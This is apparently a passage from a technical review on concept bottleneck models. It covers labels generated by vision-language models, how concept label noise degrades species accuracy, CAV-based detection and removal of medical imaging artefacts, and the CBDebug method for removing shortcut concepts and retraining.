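The simple shapes had the worst labels, perhaps because the models had seen few images like them. Debole and colleagues chose models that are cheap to run, and larger or newer ones may do much better.

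Poor concept labels often had little effect on class predictions. On CUB, a CBM trained on LLaVA's labels had an F1 of 0.66 for species, compared with 0.69 for one trained on the reference labels, but its concept quality score was 0.43 instead of 0.91. Debole and colleagues describe this score as the area under the ROC curve. Some of their values are as low as 0.17, which would be far worse than guessing, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact scores. On CelebA, where the models predict a celebrity's gender, both had an F1 of 0.95. Leakage, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.99 with LLaVA's labels and 0.41 with the reference labels.

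Labelling a part that is hidden is a particular risk. CLIP compares a phrase with the whole image, so "long striped tail" can match a photograph of a long-tailed species even when the tail is out of view. A detector has to draw a box around the part, which a person can check. Questions put to a model can allow the answer "not visible" instead of only yes or no. Checking agreement with existing labels may not expose these errors. For example, a machine that names the typical colour of a hidden tail counts as correct against CUB's class-level labels.

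### What label noise does

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect of wrong labels by flipping each training label at random with a fixed probability. These are their results for CUB:

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
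| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Concept accuracy looks tolerable even in the last row, where species accuracy has fallen sharply. Correcting every concept does not fully fix the model, because the class predictor has also learned from noisy concepts. Wrong species labels did much less damage than wrong concept labels.

The damage from label noise was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts. With 40% noise, accuracy on these concepts was 39.6%, while accuracy on the others stayed at 98.6%. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all in the vulnerable group. Rare concepts may be affected most. If 10% of photographs show a concept and 40% of labels flip, 42% of photographs are labelled "present", but only one in seven of those shows the concept.

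Park and colleagues recovered some accuracy with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours solutions where small changes to the weights increase the error only slightly. With 20% noise, it raised species accuracy from 50% to 54%. Correcting the ten most uncertain concepts then raised accuracy to 85%, compared with 66% for correcting ten chosen at random.

Randomly flipping labels only partly simulates the errors of a labelling model. If the labelling model marks the tail as visible in every image of a long-tailed species, even when it is hidden, a network can learn that consistent mistake perfectly. The mistake might barely affect species accuracy while teaching the network to rely on the wrong evidence. Park and colleagues call for a separate study of labels written by language models.

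### Marking biased images after an error

Developers can also add labels once they know what went wrong, which is often cheaper than describing every image in advance. Reveal2Revise is a procedure for finding and correcting shortcuts in a trained classifier. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, extended it so that a few examples of an artefact can help to find the rest:

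1. Group images by the evidence the network uses, and have a person inspect unusual groups for artefacts such as rulers or plasters.
2. Fit a concept activation vector (CAV), v, to the artefact, using the images found so far.
3. Score every other image as v · a(x), where a(x) is its activations. A person checks the highest scorers and corrects their labels, and the CAV is then fitted again.
4. Trace the score back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to outline the artefact.
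5. Use the labels or outlines to correct the network, then test it again with and without the artefact.

For a melanoma classifier, grouping the pixel maps revealed the black circle around microscope images, which is always in the same place. It did not reveal rulers, whose position varies, but grouping images by the relevance of internal features revealed them. In step 3, the highest-scoring images included some with rulers or pacemakers that the existing artefact labels had missed.

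Changing a network's activations can correct it without retraining. One method removes the component of the activations along the concept activation vector (CAV), but only in images that seem to contain the artefact. Pahde and colleagues tested it on ResNet50 networks with planted artefacts. In the second test set, the artefact appears in images of every class, so it no longer helps to identify the class.

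| Planted artefact | Accuracy without artefact | Accuracy with artefact in every class |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope circle, skin photographs | 87% | 60% |
| Timestamp, images of the gut | 97% | 92% |
| Extra brightness, chest x-rays | 81% | 76% |

Accuracy with the artefact improved in all three cases, but the microscope circle still cost 27 points after the correction.

The correction can also damage valid concepts if the CAV is wrong. Suppose an image has the activations (3, 2) for stripes and grass. Removing the grass direction (0, 1) leaves (3, 0), as intended. If all the example images contained both, the CAV is (0.71, 0.71), and removing it leaves (0.5, −0.5), so most of the stripe activation is lost along with the grass.

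Other steps can also fail. A dominant artefact may not form an unusual group, because the network uses it for most images of the class. Earlier layers could not separate x-rays with pacemakers from those without, but later layers could. A change in brightness has no location to outline. The outlines of the microscope circle covered little of the circle, because the networks mainly used its edge. Experts must also decide whether an unusual group is a shortcut or a rare but valid sign.

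### Removing a concept and retraining

In a CBM, a person can simply delete a concept that should not affect the class. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, found that deletion alone is unreliable. The remaining concepts may contain the same information, or the model may have relied so heavily on the deleted concept that it has little else to use. Their method, CBDebug, turns the person's choice into labels for retraining:

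1. Remove the unwanted concepts, such as "beach" and "forest" in a bird classifier.
2. Use the old model's scores for these concepts to label every training image.
3. Train a small classifier to distinguish the real pairs of concept scores and classes from pairs in which the classes have been shuffled. If η is its estimated probability that a pair is shuffled, the image gets the weight η/(1 − η).
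4. Add pictures of unwanted concepts to some images, mainly those with low weights, without changing the class label.
5. Retrain on the weighted images.

Suppose half of the birds are waterbirds, 90% of waterbirds are on water, and 90% of landbirds are on land. Waterbirds on water make up 45% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so their weight is 25/45, or about 0.56. Waterbirds on land make up 5% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so their weight is 25/5 = 5. With these weights, the background no longer predicts the class.

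Six people chose which concepts to remove from two kinds of concept bottleneck model (CBM). PIP-Net represents concepts as image patches, while the post-hoc CBM uses CLIP's scores for short phrases. The table shows accuracy in the worst group, which for Waterbirds is the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. MetaShift, like Waterbirds, is a dataset with a known shortcut.

| Model and dataset | Original | Removal only | Removal and ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
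|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Removal alone made the post-hoc CBM worse on both datasets, probably because it has only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net, and so had fewer alternatives. After users removed concepts such as "beach" and "lake", ordinary retraining produced a model that relied on other background concepts, "water" and "bamboo". CBDebug's most important concepts were all parts of birds.

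A language model can also choose the concepts to remove. On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On Waterbirds, removal alone left worst-group accuracy at 2.5%, and CBDebug raised it to 58.3%. When people chose the concepts, the post-hoc CBM's 51.9% on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 16 points, and weighting without added pictures did slightly better, at 55.6%. CBDebug treats a concept as bad for the whole task, so it cannot remove "water" for one class and keep it for another.

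Enouen and Galhotra retrained only the final linear layer of the post-hoc CBM, so the concept scores did not change. If CLIP's score for "hooked seabird beak" partly reflects the sea behind the bird, it still does after retraining. The higher accuracy in the worst group shows that the class prediction depends less on the background, but it does not show that the beak score comes from the beak.
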